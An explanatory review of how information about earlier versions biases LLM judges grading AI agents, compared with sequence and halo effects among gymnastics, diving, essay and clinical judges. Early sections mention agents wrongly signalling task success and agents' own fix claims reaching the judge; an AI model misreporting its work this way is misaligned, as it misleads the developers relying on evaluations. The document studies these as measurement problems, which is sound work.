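# How knowledge of earlier versions distorts model-based evaluation of AI agents

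## What a judge may know about earlier versions, and when it matters

An LLM judge is a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) used to score, accept or compare the output of people or AI systems. Developers use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and simple automatic measures, such as counting the words an answer shares with a reference answer, are poorly suited to open-ended work. Much of that work now comes from AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use tools such as a web browser or code editor, and leave a record of what they did.

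Teams often rewrite an agent's instructions, swap its underlying model or send a piece of its work back for correction, and then grade again. By the second grading, there is an earlier version, usually with a verdict attached and often with a note on what has changed since. History here means anything the judge receives about earlier versions or earlier judgments beyond the work now in front of it. It can pull the new score towards the old one or push it away, but it can also be good evidence, which makes the problem harder. People who score gymnastics routines, mark essays or referee scientific papers face the same problem.

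### How an LLM judge grades an agent

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents judging as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work, C is whatever else the judge receives with it (marking criteria, reference answers, examples), and ŷ is the verdict. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same formula and notes that C often includes dialogue history. The model generates its verdict from x and C together, so any sentence in C can alter the verdict, including one about an earlier version of the work.

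The verdict usually takes one of three forms: a single score, for instance from 1 to 10; a yes or no, which in practice means accepting the work or sending it back; or a choice of the better of two outputs, sometimes with a tie allowed. These formats do not always agree. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLMs-as-Judges* that a judge can give output A a 5 and output B a 4 when it scores them separately, and still fail to prefer A when it sees them side by side. The measured size of an improvement between versions may therefore depend on the format. In a direct comparison of old and new, the old version is part of the work being judged and does not count as history, but a note telling the judge which version is newer would.

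Evaluating agents involves a further choice between grading the record of the run and grading its result. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the result is whether a reservation exists in the database. A judge that reads only the record has to infer the result, and judges are not good at this. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested how well five judge models could separate real successes from runs in which the agent wrongly signalled success, using simulated customer service tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, no combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help. They tended to take long, complicated sequences of actions as a sign that the agent had finished the job.

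Such mistakes do the most harm when the judge passes a failed run. According to *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026), this inflates the reported success rate, hides regressions (tasks the agent used to complete but no longer does) and leads developers to select worse agents. Anthropic recommends that regression tests start with a pass rate near 100%, so that any decline is a warning. A judge whose scores are influenced by the previous round could hide that decline.

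### How history reaches the judge

A judge most simply learns about earlier versions in a revision loop, where it grades a draft, the agent revises it and the judge grades again. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* documents a commercial version. A grader checks the work against written criteria and returns a verdict such as "needs revision", with its reasons, and the agent tries again, three times by default and at most twenty. *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026) shows one such run on a research brief about the economics of electric-car charging stations. The first draft met five of the seven content requirements. The second met six, and failed because it cited a press release where the criteria demanded a company's annual or quarterly report. The third passed. Each round uses a new grader, which sees the criteria and the brief but, by design, none of the earlier verdicts. If a developer runs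 the whole loop in one conversation, the grader does see its earlier verdicts, without the developer having chosen this.

An engineer at Anthropic describes a loop in which one agent designs web pages and another grades them over 5 to 15 rounds. The engineer gave the grader worked examples with detailed scores, partly to reduce score drift between rounds. Scores generally rose, but the engineer regularly preferred a page from the middle of the run to the last one, so a newer version isn't necessarily better.

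Software projects supply history even where nobody has built a loop. Programmers attach a short message to each change they save (a commit message), list the changes in each release (a changelog), and submit changes for approval in a "pull request" with a title and a description. GitHub, the largest host of such projects, offers an AI reviewer called Copilot code review, which accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the site, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. GitHub's *Application card* for these products lists the pull request's title and description among the things that can enter the reviewer's prompt. It also explains that GitHub's coding agent, after its first run, updates the description with the changes it made. An agent's claim to have fixed a fault can therefore reach the judge that decides whether the fault is fixed.

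The reviewer can also keep memory across reviews and read linked issues and pull requests. GitHub warns that on a second review it may repeat comments that the programmer has already resolved. Repetition by itself is little proof that the reviewer knows about the earlier review, since the same model reading much the same code may simply find the same things again. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways in which a judge may still see an old score: as a tag on a revised item, as a label from an earlier stage of processing, or as the result of a previous round of self-assessment.

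A judge may receive information without changing its verdict. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) describes a randomised test on 2,100 combinations of a coding agent and a reported software fault. The judge saw the agent's patch alone, with the agent's own closing message, or with a message the same agent had written about a different fault. Replacing the unrelated message with the real one changed the rate of wrong acceptances by −1.22, +0.24 and +0.73 percentage points for three judge models, and none of these differences is distinguishable from chance. This is a reason not to assume that whatever an agent writes about its work must sway the judge. However, a closing message is not quite a claim about an earlier version, so the test does not settle whether knowledge of earlier versions affects the verdict.

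### Four kinds of history

The word covers rather different things, and it pays to keep them apart.

A judge gets the most information about an earlier version from the work itself, such as the previous draft, the old patch or the record of the last run. It can then identify what changed and assess the old version's quality for itself.

A prior score is a number or label that an earlier judge gave an earlier version. It is compact and looks authoritative, but the current judge cannot check it without seeing that version.

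A revision label is a statement that the work is revised, newer or already fixed, without a score. Examples are "This is a revision" and a commit message saying that the login page works again. When the agent being evaluated supplies the label, it has an interest in the outcome.

Finally, a judge may know its own verdicts on other items. If it grades fifty answers in one conversation, it can see its first twelve verdicts when it grades the thirteenth answer. Some systems also store findings on purpose. You et al. describe judges that keep collections of past failures and consult them in later cases. By contrast, in *Counsel* (2026), a collection of graded agent runs, the judge sees the information the agent had at each step but not its own verdicts on earlier steps. An evaluation can therefore show a judge earlier work without showing it earlier judgments.

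In practice, a judge often has all four at once. If it stays in one conversation through a revision loop, it has the old draft, the old score, the knowledge that this is a second attempt, and its own previous reasoning. If its score then changes, nobody can tell which of these caused the change. Even careful experiments have this problem. The prompt that Kapetanovic and colleagues used to present a prior score also contained an attempt number, so they don't attribute the whole effect to the score.

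### Assimilation, contrast and anchoring

A shift is a change in score relative to blind judging, in which the same judge grades the same work with all history withheld. Assimilation is a shift towards the earlier score or the quality of the earlier work, and contrast is a shift away from either.

Suppose version 1 of a report deserves 3.0 on a scale from 0 to 5, version 2 deserves 4.0, and a blind judge would score both correctly. The true gain is 1.0. A judge that moves its score for version 2 a fifth of the way back towards the old score (assimilation) reports 3.8, so the gain appears to be 0.8. A judge that moves equally far in the other direction reports 4.2, so the gain appears to be 1.2. If the passing score is 4.0, assimilation causes the judge to reject a report that deserved to pass.

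Assimilation makes a judge too strict when the work has improved and too generous when it has declined, and contrast does the reverse. If version 1 deserves 4.5 and a bad edit lowers version 2 to 3.9, the assimilating judge reports 4.02 and passes the worse version, while the contrasting judge reports 3.78 and exaggerates the decline. Assimilation makes versions look more alike than they are, which is a problem for a team that grades its agent to find out whether the last change helped or hurt.

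A revision label alone fits the scheme less neatly. It contains no old score, and if the judge has no information about the old version's quality, the new score has no definite value to move toward or away from. We can only say whether the label raised or lowered the score.

Anchoring is narrower than assimilation. It is the pull of a previously seen number on a later numerical estimate, even when that number has nothing to do with the question. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite a classic experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who had seen the wheel stop at 10 estimated 25%, and those who had seen it stop at 65 estimated 45%. A prior score can affect a judge in the same way, and the result would be assimilation. But a judge can also assimilate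 without seeing a number, for example when a weak first draft makes it view the second less favourably.

### When using history is right

Real judges are noisy. If a judge's reading of the present work is unreliable and the history contains information about that work, ignoring the history discards that information. The discussion so far has left this out by treating the blind judge as correct and every departure from its judgment as an error.

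Statistics has a standard answer for how much weight the history deserves. Let x be the judge's reading of the present version, with variance s² (the average squared size of its error). Let p be an estimate of the present version's quality based on history alone, with variance t². If the two errors are independent and neither estimate leans systematically high or low, the best weighted average is

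(x/s² + p/t²) / (1/s² + 1/t²).

Each estimate counts in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by its variance. If x = 4.2 with s = 0.5, and p = 3.0 with t = 1.0, the reading has a precision of 4 and the history a precision of 1, so the answer is (16.8 + 3.0)/5 = 3.96. This judge, like the one in the earlier example, has moved a fifth of the way towards the old score. The move is the best choice here, but it was a mistake in the earlier example because the reading of version 2 contained no error for the history to correct. Somebody who saw only the scores could not tell the two judges apart.

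With these numbers, using the history reduces the typical error modestly, from 0.50 to about 0.45. The reduction would be larger for a noisier judge and smaller if the history were a poorer guide. With t = 2.0, for example, the answer is 4.13, almost the same as the plain reading.

The formula is also easy to misuse. The quantity p estimates the present version's score, and the old score is only an input to that estimate. If revisions in some workflow typically add 0.8 points, an old score of 3.0 implies p = 3.8, and the combined answer rises from 3.96 to 4.12. The variance t² has to cover both the error in the old score and the variation in how much revisions achieve. The errors in the two scores may also be correlated. A judge that favors long answers will have overrated versions 1 and 2 for the same reason, and averaging does not remove an error that both scores share. Finally, the reading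 x must be blind. If the judge could see the old score, that score has already influenced x, and the formula counts it again.

A shift towards an old score proves bias only where the history carries no information about the present work. In an ordinary revision loop it nearly always carries some, since the quality of a first draft tends to predict the quality of the second. Researchers therefore do best to break that link themselves. Kapetanovic and colleagues kept each text fixed and drew the "prior score" at random, which made it, in their words, "uninformative by construction". Any systematic change in the judge's scores must then come from what accompanied the text. They acknowledge that seeing earlier ratings can improve calibration among human raters whose scores are noisy.

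Even with random prior scores, the experiment does not show that the judges reasoned badly, because the prompt presented the scores as genuine. A sensible grader who believed the prompt would give them some weight, as the formula recommends. The experiment does show that a false prior score can corrupt the grade, which is what a developer needs to know. Researchers usually cannot randomise the past in records of real competitions or marking, so they have to find some part of the history that varied for reasons unrelated to the present performance, such as a starting order drawn by lot.

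## Gymnastics and diving judges

Gymnastics judges are allowed to watch athletes train in the days before a competition and warm up before it starts. A judge may therefore have seen a gymnast perform the same move, well or badly, shortly before scoring it. This is the closest parallel in sport to an LLM judge that has seen an earlier draft. Researchers have also studied how the previous competitor's performance influences judging. That effect is easier to investigate because results are published, but it involves a different performer, so it is only indirectly relevant to the question of earlier versions.

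### A move the judge has seen before

*Prior Processing Effects on Gymnastic Judging* (Ste-Marie and Lee, 1991) reports three experiments that imitate the sequence of warm-up and competition. Ste-Marie's master's thesis, *Effects of Prior Processing on Judging Gymnastics* (1989), describes them in detail. Four gymnasts performed each move many times on film. For each move, the experiments used two one-second clips of the same gymnast from this film, one flawless and one with a single fault of form, such as bent legs or unpointed toes.

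The first experiment tested 24 certified Canadian judges. In the study phase, each judge watched 80 clips and reported after each one whether the move was flawless or faulty. The test phase began about two minutes later and repeated the task with 64 clips, of which 48 counted. Of those 48, 16 were exact repeats from the study phase, 16 showed the same gymnast doing the same move as in the study phase but in the other version, and 16 were new. Each move was used in all three conditions across different judges, so a move that was hard to judge could not distort the comparison. The percentages of correct judgments were as follows.

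| Clip shown in the test | Same version seen earlier | Move not seen earlier | Other version seen earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 88.5 | 84.7 | 79.8 |
| Faulty | 68.8 | 66.2 | 64.2 |
| Both together | 78.7 | 75.4 | 72.1 |

The judges showed assimilation, meaning that their judgments shifted toward what they had seen before, and this happened in both directions. They wrongly found fault with 20% of flawless moves if they had earlier seen the gymnast get the move wrong, compared with 15% of flawless moves that were new to them. They missed 36% of faults after seeing a clean version, compared with 34% in new moves. Repeats and changes were equally common, so the earlier performance gave no indication of whether the gymnast would make a fault this time, and any influence it had on the judges counts as bias.

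The evidence for harm is weaker than the table suggests. Only the difference between repeated and altered moves was statistically significant, with new moves falling in between. Part of that difference may be the benefit of seeing an identical clip twice, rather than harm from having seen a different version. Comparing altered moves with new ones measures the harm alone, and that difference was 3.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

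Half the judges were novices with one to three years' experience, and half were experts with at least ten. The experts were much better at spotting faults in the test (73% against 59%), but their memories affected them about as much. Averaging the thesis's figures for flawless and faulty clips gives a gap between repeated and altered moves of 6.9 points for experts and 6.3 for novices. These gaps are similar, but with twelve judges in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large difference in susceptibility.

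In the second experiment, Ste-Marie told 15 other judges about the first result and asked them not to let their earlier judgments influence the later ones. Accuracy was 71.2% for repeated moves, 68.2% for new ones and 66.2% for altered ones. The order was the same as in the first experiment and the gap between the extremes shrank from 6.6 points to 5.0, but the differences were no longer significant. The published article describes the influence as reduced but not eliminated. That is a fair reading of the trend, but the experiment was too small to distinguish a reduced effect from an unchanged one or from none. Unlike in the first experiment, the judges also had to decide, after judging each clip, whether they had seen exactly that clip before, and some said it was hard to put this question aside while judging form. Any reduction may therefore be due as much to the extra question as to the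 warning.

Judges assessed an altered clip's form correctly 66.9% of the time when they correctly called it new, and 65.5% of the time when they mistook it for the old clip. Ste-Marie concludes that judges can notice that a performance has changed and still be unable to discount the earlier one. Another possibility is that some judges called the clip new because they had forgotten the first one altogether. Still, if the bias came only from confusing the two clips, the difference would probably be bigger.

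The third experiment, with 14 judges, found that seeing a move twice beforehand did not strengthen the effect. The gap between repeated and altered moves was 11.9 points after one viewing and 11.3 after two viewings spaced ten moves apart, and it disappeared after two viewings in immediate succession. A side result from the study phase is more relevant to repeated grading. When a faulty move was repeated after ten others, detection of the fault rose from 65.6% to 77.3%, but when it was repeated immediately, detection stayed at about 73%. Ste-Marie suggests that the judges did not properly re-examine a move that was repeated immediately, and so tended to repeat their first verdict, right or wrong.

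Across the three experiments, 53 judges averaged 76.2% correct on repeated moves, 72.2% on new moves and 68.4% on altered moves. Differences this large would arise by chance about once in a thousand times, so the overall pattern is much more secure than the result of any one experiment. These are percentages of correct answers about one-second clips, with faults chosen to be hard to see, and they cannot be converted into percentages of a gymnast's score. The gap between them therefore cannot be compared, as it is in the thesis, with the less than 4% of the score that separated the gold medallist from tenth place at the 1984 and 1988 Olympics.

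The effect also lasts at least a week. In *Enduring memory-influenced biases in gymnastic judging*, Ste-Marie and Valiquette (1996) tested judges immediately, a day later or a week later. At every delay, judges were most accurate on repeated moves and least accurate on altered ones. The gap may have shrunk over time, but a week is long enough to matter in practice. In the Journal of Young Investigators' *Why Gymnastics Judges Will Never Get a Perfect "10"* (2017), Ste-Marie points out that a performance in the qualifying rounds may bias a judge's decisions in the final.

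In all these experiments, the judges both watched the earlier version and announced a verdict on it. This makes it hard to separate the effect of remembering the performance from the effect of remembering their own judgment. A judge who watches a warm-up without marking it might or might not be less affected.

### The previous competitor

Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner (2006), in *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison*, asked whether a gymnast's score depends on the gymnast before. In scores from the 2004 Olympic Games they found assimilation, meaning that competitors scored higher after a good performance and lower after a poor one. They then ran experiments with students and experienced gymnastics judges, varying how similar two successive athletes seemed. They did this with a preliminary task meant to make participants look for similarities or differences, and by presenting the athletes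 as coming from the same country or from different ones. Scores moved towards the preceding performance when the athletes seemed similar and away from it when they seemed different.

The experiments are stronger evidence than the Olympic scores, because in real competitions consecutive athletes often deserve similar scores. Most elite international meets include a team competition, and *Cultural Bias* (2020), a study of gymnastics judging and trade agreements, notes that coaches order their athletes strategically to maximise the team's score. By tradition, the weakest goes first and the best last. Suppose five team-mates deserve 8.8, 9.0, 9.2, 9.4 and 9.6 and perform in that order. A perfectly accurate judge will give each gymnast a score close to the previous one, so consecutive scores will correlate strongly even without bias.

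The effect has been hard to find where the order of competitors does not depend on ability. Rotthoff examined the 2009 World Championships, which had no team competition, and found no influence of the preceding gymnast. Helder (2023), in the bachelor's thesis *Imperfections in a sport striving for perfection*, reviews later work that also found none, including a study by Joustra and colleagues with around 1,400 observations. Helder then compared each gymnast's score in women's apparatus finals, where a draw decides the order, with her qualifying score, and again found no effect of the previous competitor. Helder cautions that opposing influences might cancel out. If some judges assimilate and others contrast, as the experiments with perceived similarity would allow, the average effect could be close to zero even though individual scores were wrong.

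A draw does not remove every difficulty, because the waiting gymnast may also have watched the previous routine. Helder gives the example of a fall that makes the next competitor nervous. The next score would then be lower because the performance was worse, rather than because of an error by the judge. Only an experiment that shows judges the same recorded routine after different preceding routines can rule out this explanation.

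### Contrast in synchronised diving

Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, expected assimilation but reported the opposite. Kramer analysed 3,872 scores from the finals of four events at each of the 2012 and 2016 Olympics. Eight pairs of divers compete in each final, over five rounds for women and six for men. Eleven judges score every dive from 0 to 10, some marking one diver's execution and others the pair's synchronisation. A computer draws the order of the pairs for the first round, and the order stays the same in later rounds.

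Kramer correlated each score with the score the same judge gave to the previous dive. A positive correlation would suggest assimilation and a negative one contrast. The correlations were positive in all eight events when calculated over a whole final. But divers attempt harder dives in later rounds and score lower on them, so high scores cluster early in a final and low scores late, which pushes the correlation up. To remove the effect of this decline, Kramer calculated the correlations within each round and then combined them. They became negative in most events.

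| Event | Whole final | Within rounds | Within rounds, allowing for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 women's 10 m | 0.28 | −0.33 | −0.37 |
| 2012 women's 3 m | 0.15 | −0.19 | −0.27 |
| 2012 men's 10 m | 0.09 | −0.32 | −0.24 |
| 2012 men's 3 m | 0.22 | −0.25 | −0.18 |
| 2016 women's 10 m | 0.27 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| 2016 women's 3 m | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 2016 men's 10 m | 0.09 | −0.23 | −0.27 |
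| 2016 men's 3 m | 0.04 | −0.36 | −0.38 |

Six of the eight events show contrast within rounds. Kramer calls most of the effects medium-sized in The Conversation's *Our psychological biases mean order matters when we judge items in sequence*. A correlation of −0.33 means that the preceding score accounts for about 11% of the variation in a judge's scores within a round. The proposed explanation is that judges of synchronised diving look for differences between two divers and carry the habit over to the next pair.

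However, the analysis compares these figures with zero, which is the wrong baseline even for an unbiased judge. If eight scores are in random order and one is above their mean, the other seven must average below the mean, by a seventh of the amount by which the first is above it. The next score is one of those seven, so correlations within rounds of eight dives will average about −0.14 even if no judge is influenced by the previous dive. The eight within-round figures in the table average −0.21, so some contrast may remain, but much less than the raw numbers suggest. The two women's events of 2016 look, if anything, like mild assimilation.

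The fixed order adds to the uncertainty. Each event yields 55 or 66 correlations, one for each judge in each round, which is why the reported margins of error are narrow. But if the draw alternates strong and weak pairs, that order repeats in every round for all eleven judges, and they will all show negative correlations. The dataset contains only eight draws. The study is good evidence that the direction of an apparent bias can depend on how the scores are grouped, but rather weak evidence that diving judges show a contrast effect.

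Kramer also points out that the order is fixed, so if judges contrast, a pair drawn to follow the favourites loses marks in every round. Kramer suggests a fresh draw for each round. If judges assimilate, the pair gains marks in every round instead, and a fresh draw would spread that advantage too.

### Expectations from the team order

The running order can also sway a judge. In team competitions, coaches usually save their best gymnast for last, so a judge who knows this may expect more from gymnasts who appear late. This can happen even if the judge has seen no earlier performance by that gymnast or any other. A late place resembles a revision label shown to an LLM judge, because it raises the expected quality of the work without giving a score.

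The first evidence came from edited videotapes. Sports Illustrated's *A gymnastics critic says the later you perform the better you score* (1984) describes how John Scheer, a professor at the University of Nebraska, filmed a college meet in 1973 and made a second set of tapes in which the first and fourth gymnasts of selected teams swapped places. Twelve nationally certified judges scored the routines. Scheer concluded from this line of research that gymnasts in the first third of the order were at a significant disadvantage. Because the routines were identical, neither ability nor nerves can explain a difference in scores between the tapes.

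Plessner (1999), in *Expectation biases in gymnastics judging*, used a similar design to find out where the advantage arises. Forty-eight judges scored videotaped routines from a men's team competition, with the target routines placed either first or fifth. Position affected the scores, depending on how difficult the routine was to judge. Part of the effect arose because judges perceived individual elements of the routine differently, and the rest came from shortcuts they used to arrive at a score.

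Low scores at the start could also have another explanation. Fasold (2015) explains in *A theory based intervention* that judges avoid extreme marks early in a series because they do not yet know how good or bad the later performances will be. This would lower the mark for an excellent first routine even if the judge had no expectations about team order. But this explanation concerns how judges turn an impression into a mark, and Plessner's judges already differed in what they saw, so expectation probably did contribute.

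Outside the experiment, the expectation is often correct, and a judge with a poor view of a routine could reduce error by using it. But the score would then depend partly on the order the coach chose, and a team that put a strong gymnast first would lose marks.

A draw sets the order in individual finals, so a late place implies nothing about ability. Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Start order and medal outcomes*, analysed 580 appearances in men's apparatus finals at three Olympics and nine World Championships. Start order was not significantly related to final ranking or to winning a medal on any of the six apparatuses. A comparison of the early and late halves of the finals found a difference only on the pommel horse, where the late half won 23 medals from 49 appearances and the early half won 13 from 48. With six apparatuses to test, one such result could easily be chance. The study is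 some evidence against a general effect of order, but it does not show whether the previous gymnast affects a judge's score. In a random order, gymnasts in both halves are equally likely to follow a strong competitor, so judges could be influenced by the previous gymnast every time without giving either half an advantage.

Fung, Han and Mickevics (2025), in *Using structural equation modelling to reassess bias in judging the vault event*, found "no empirical evidence of bias" in men's vault. They analysed 133 scores from the qualifying round of the 2022 World Championships with a structural equation model, a set of linked regression equations estimated together. The difficulty of the vault was the best predictor of a gymnast's ranking, which is expected because the difficulty score is part of the total that determines the ranking. The seven execution judges came from seven countries, and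 nationality had almost no bearing on their scores (a coefficient of −0.008, well within chance). This is evidence against national favouritism on that panel. But a test of nationality would not detect a judge who remembered a gymnast's fall in training and marked down a clean vault because of it.

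## Essay markers, supervisors and clinical examiners

In a large written examination, a marker may read several hundred essays a day in random order. Because the order is random, researchers can study how one essay affects the next one's score without a problem found in many sports results, where strong competitors tend to follow strong competitors. But the previous essay comes from a different candidate, so it only loosely resembles an earlier version of the same agent. Closer parallels are teachers who grade a student they have already heard speak, and supervisors who receive a report on a trainee before watching the trainee work.

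### Essays marked in sequence

In early laboratory experiments, college students gave the same mediocre essays higher scores after poor essays than after good ones, a contrast effect. Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017) review this work in *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* and point out that the raters were usually untrained and scored only a few essays. Their own study of trained markers found assimilation.

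The data come from the English test in a Chinese province's 2011 university entrance examination. Students wrote at least 60 words about a series of pictures, for up to 20 points. In five days, 88 markers gave 146,727 scores to 67,500 essays, or more than 330 scores per marker per day. The markers received the essays in random order. Two markers scored each essay independently, and a third scored it if the first two differed by four points or more.

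Every score in such data belongs both to an essay and to a marker. Each marker scores many essays and each essay goes to several markers, so an analysis that treats the scores as independent will overstate its own precision. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a cross-classified model, which gives each essay and each marker a separate adjustment:

score = Xβ + u(essay) + u(marker) + e

Xβ is the part of the score that the measured predictors explain. The two u terms are the essay's remaining quality and the marker's general leniency, and e is the remainder. The predictors were the student's marks on two other parts of the test and the share of the marker's previous nine scores that fell in the top band (16 to 20 points). A positive coefficient for that share means assimilation.

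The coefficient was 1.79, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model is right) of 1.72 to 1.86. An essay that followed nine high scores would therefore receive, on average, 1.79 points more than an equally good essay that followed none. Runs of nine were very rare. The difference between following four high scores and following one, a more typical comparison, was about 0.6 points, or 13% of a standard deviation. This is a small shift, but Zhao and colleagues note that one or two points near the top of the scale could determine whether a student got into university.

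Although the essays were in random order, the markers themselves may have changed over the day. A marker who is generous for an hour will give many high scores in that hour, and most of them will follow other high scores, even if no essay affects the mark of the next. The model's adjustment for leniency does not remove this effect, because the adjustment is constant for each marker. The second set of scores would allow a sharper test. If the previous essays pull the mark, a marker should score higher after essays that other markers also rated highly, whereas if a passing mood is responsible, the other markers' ratings of those essays should make no difference.

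Zhao and colleagues suggest three reasons why trained markers assimilate when students contrast: the essays all described the same pictures and so were hard to tell apart, the markers were confident in their judgments, and the long days left them little energy for careful comparison. They also cite a 2011 study by Attali, who found assimilation among professional essay raters and a weaker effect when more time passed between ratings. Attali attributes the assimilation to professional marking becoming partly automatic.

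Some of the study's own results fit this account poorly. More experienced markers assimilated less, with the coefficient falling by 0.12 for each earlier occasion on which they had done similar work. They should have assimilated more if practice makes marking automatic and automatic marking causes assimilation. The effect also varied between individuals, from 0.06 to 4.52, and for seven of the 88 markers the interval included zero. Markers whose essays often needed a third opinion assimilated most, but this is partly because a marker whose scores depend on the previous essays will disagree with colleagues more often. An analysis of the United States medical licensing examination, with a similar method and predictors, found contrast, so training alone evidently does not determine the direction of the effect.

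How a judge approaches the comparison may matter more. In *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Sequential Judgments* (Haar, 2004), participants played a teacher and graded two students from written or recorded examinations. The first student did either well or badly, and a seemingly unrelated task beforehand led participants to look for either similarities or differences. Looking for similarities made assimilation more likely, and looking for differences made contrast more likely, as in the gymnastics experiments by Damisch and colleagues. Over three experiments, assimilation was the stronger effect.

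Haar then let participants choose the questions in a simulated oral examination. They asked harder questions when they expected a good student, especially at the start. An expectation can therefore change the evidence an examiner collects as well as the mark they give for it. Experiments in which every marker reads the same finished essay cannot detect the effect on the evidence collected.

### Clinical examiners and the previous trainee

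Doctors who assess trainees showed a clear contrast effect in experiments. In 2011, 41 senior physicians from England and Wales were randomly assigned to watch and score three good or three poor filmed performances by newly qualified doctors interviewing patients. All of them then scored the same three borderline performances on a six-point scale. The average was 2.7 after the good films and 3.4 after the poor ones. The earlier films explained 24% of the variation in scores, and the physicians' general strictness or leniency explained 18%. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, put the contrast effect on pass decisions for borderline candidates at 31 percentage points.

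A single earlier film is enough to produce the effect. Yeates, Cardell and colleagues (2015), in *Relatively speaking*, randomly assigned 61 clinicians to see good, borderline and poor performances in different orders. A good performance averaged 5.01 after a poor one and 4.36 with no earlier film. This is a Cohen's d of 1.3, or 1.3 times the typical spread of the scores. A borderline performance averaged 2.96 after a good one and 3.55 with no earlier film (d = 0.7), so contrast worked in both directions. The clinicians' written comments also became more or less favourable in the same way, though they covered the same topics. The earlier film had apparently changed their opinion of the trainee, not just how they turned that opinion into a number.

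The effect did not appear in a real examination. Yeates and colleagues (2022) used data from a medical school in England, where third-year students moved between stations and performed a clinical task at each. Between live students, examiners also scored films of other students doing the same task. Different examiners saw the same film at different points, so the researchers could compare its scores after relatively strong and relatively weak students. On a scale from 6 to 27, the films averaged 19.5 after stronger students and 18.9 after weaker ones. This difference was well within chance and in the direction of assimilation.

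This null result comes from 157 scores by 38 examiners. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly −0.8 to +2.0 points, where a negative value means contrast. Yeates and colleagues give d = 0.6 as a typical contrast effect in the earlier experiments. That would be about −2.2 points on this scale, so an effect of that size is unlikely here. But the conditions were milder than in those experiments. The preceding students were on average only three or four points better or worse than the filmed one, and just 36% of the weaker groups averaged below the pass mark. The examiners also knew the correct diagnosis and had prompts written for the particular task, which may have given them a firmer standard than the previous student.

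In the same data, scores did fall over time. Examiners gave a film 19.9 points on average if they saw it among the first eight performances and 18.6 if they saw it later (d = 0.35). This is a separate problem for comparing two versions of a piece of work, because an examiner who grows stricter during the day will mark down whichever version comes second.

### A student the marker already knows

In *Preventing halo bias in grading the work of university students*, Malouff, Stein and colleagues (2014) tested whether a student's earlier work affects the mark for later work. They randomly assigned 159 university teachers and teaching assistants to grade a good oral presentation by a student, a poor one by the same student, or none. All then graded the same piece of written work by that student.

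Graders who had seen the good presentation gave the written work significantly higher marks than those who had seen the poor one, and graders who had seen neither gave marks in between. This is assimilation, and educational researchers call it the halo effect, in which a judgment of one quality or performance spreads to another. The presentation a grader saw was chosen at random, so any influence it had on the mark was an error.

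In a normal course, a student who speaks well about a subject will probably also write well about it. An essay mark that took the speaking into account would still be a poor record of the essay, because it would count the presentation twice if the presentation had its own mark. Malouff and colleagues recommend keeping students anonymous, but this would not prevent the sequence effects among Zhao's markers, who could be influenced by the previous essay without knowing anything about the candidate.

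Assimilation may have been more likely because an oral presentation and an essay are different kinds of work. The graders could not easily compare the two feature by feature, but they could form an impression of a good or a weak student and carry it over. A second draft is much easier to compare closely with the first.

### Watching earlier work and reading about it

Psychologists who study performance appraisal at work have tested more direct comparisons. *Effects of Previous Performance on Evaluations of Present Performance* (1985) describes an experiment in which 82 people watched three filmed lectures by the same lecturer. One group saw two good lectures and the other saw two poor ones, before both saw a third of average quality. The group that had seen the poor lectures rated the third more favourably and gave more favourable reports of how often the lecturer showed several specific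 behaviours. This is a contrast effect, the opposite of what Malouff and colleagues found, although in both studies the judges had watched earlier work by the same person.

In a follow-up, 71 people watched the same films but rated the last lecture from memory a day later. The contrast was weak and no longer significant. If distorted memory had caused the first result, a day's delay should have strengthened it, so the result more likely came from what people noticed while they watched.

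Neither group had rated the average lecture without seeing others first, so the experiment cannot show whether the good lectures lowered its rating, the poor lectures raised it, or both. In Kravitz and Balzer's *Context effects in performance appraisal* (1992), 123 students rated an average lecture after two good lectures, after two poor ones, or after none. A comparison of the first two groups suggested contrast, as before. With the proper baselines, however, there was assimilation after good lectures and contrast after poor ones. The average lecture apparently gained from good predecessors and gained more from poor ones, and the usual comparison showed only the difference between the two gains. The gain after good lectures is less certain, because Kravitz and Balzer found problems with the way they had created the good context. They advise researchers to abandon the two-group design.

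A delay before rating can also reverse the influence. In *Effects of Subsequent Performance on Evaluations of Previous Performance*, 183 people saw the average lecture first, followed by two good or two poor ones. When they rated the lectures after a delay, their ratings of the first moved towards the quality of the later ones. A supervisor who compares this year's work with a memory of last year's may therefore underestimate the change.

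The results differ when judges only read or hear about the earlier performance. *The Influence of Prior Performance Information on Ratings of Current Performance* (Humphrey-Murto, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2019) reviews 24 studies from several fields in which raters received such second-hand information and then judged a single performance by the same person. A strong majority, 22, reported assimilation. The effect was larger when the information was extreme or negative, when the performance was one of the first the rater saw, and when the rater had a heavier mental load. It was smaller when standards were specific or raters were motivated. The count of 22 does not give the average size of the effect, and journals may be less willing to publish studies that find no effect.

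Second-hand information about past performance does not always pull a rating towards it. Reilly (1998), in *The Influence of Indirect Knowledge of Previous Performance on Ratings*, compared raters who had read favourable information about a person's past work with raters who had read none. All of them then watched a film of the person at work. The information only slightly raised ratings of a college lecturer, whose job the raters knew well. It greatly raised untrained raters' scores for a salesperson, but raters trained to avoid common errors marked the salesperson well down after reading it. They may have overcorrected for the good report. Such training can evidently replace one bias with its opposite, and a supervisor who saw only that the original bias had gone might conclude that the training had worked.

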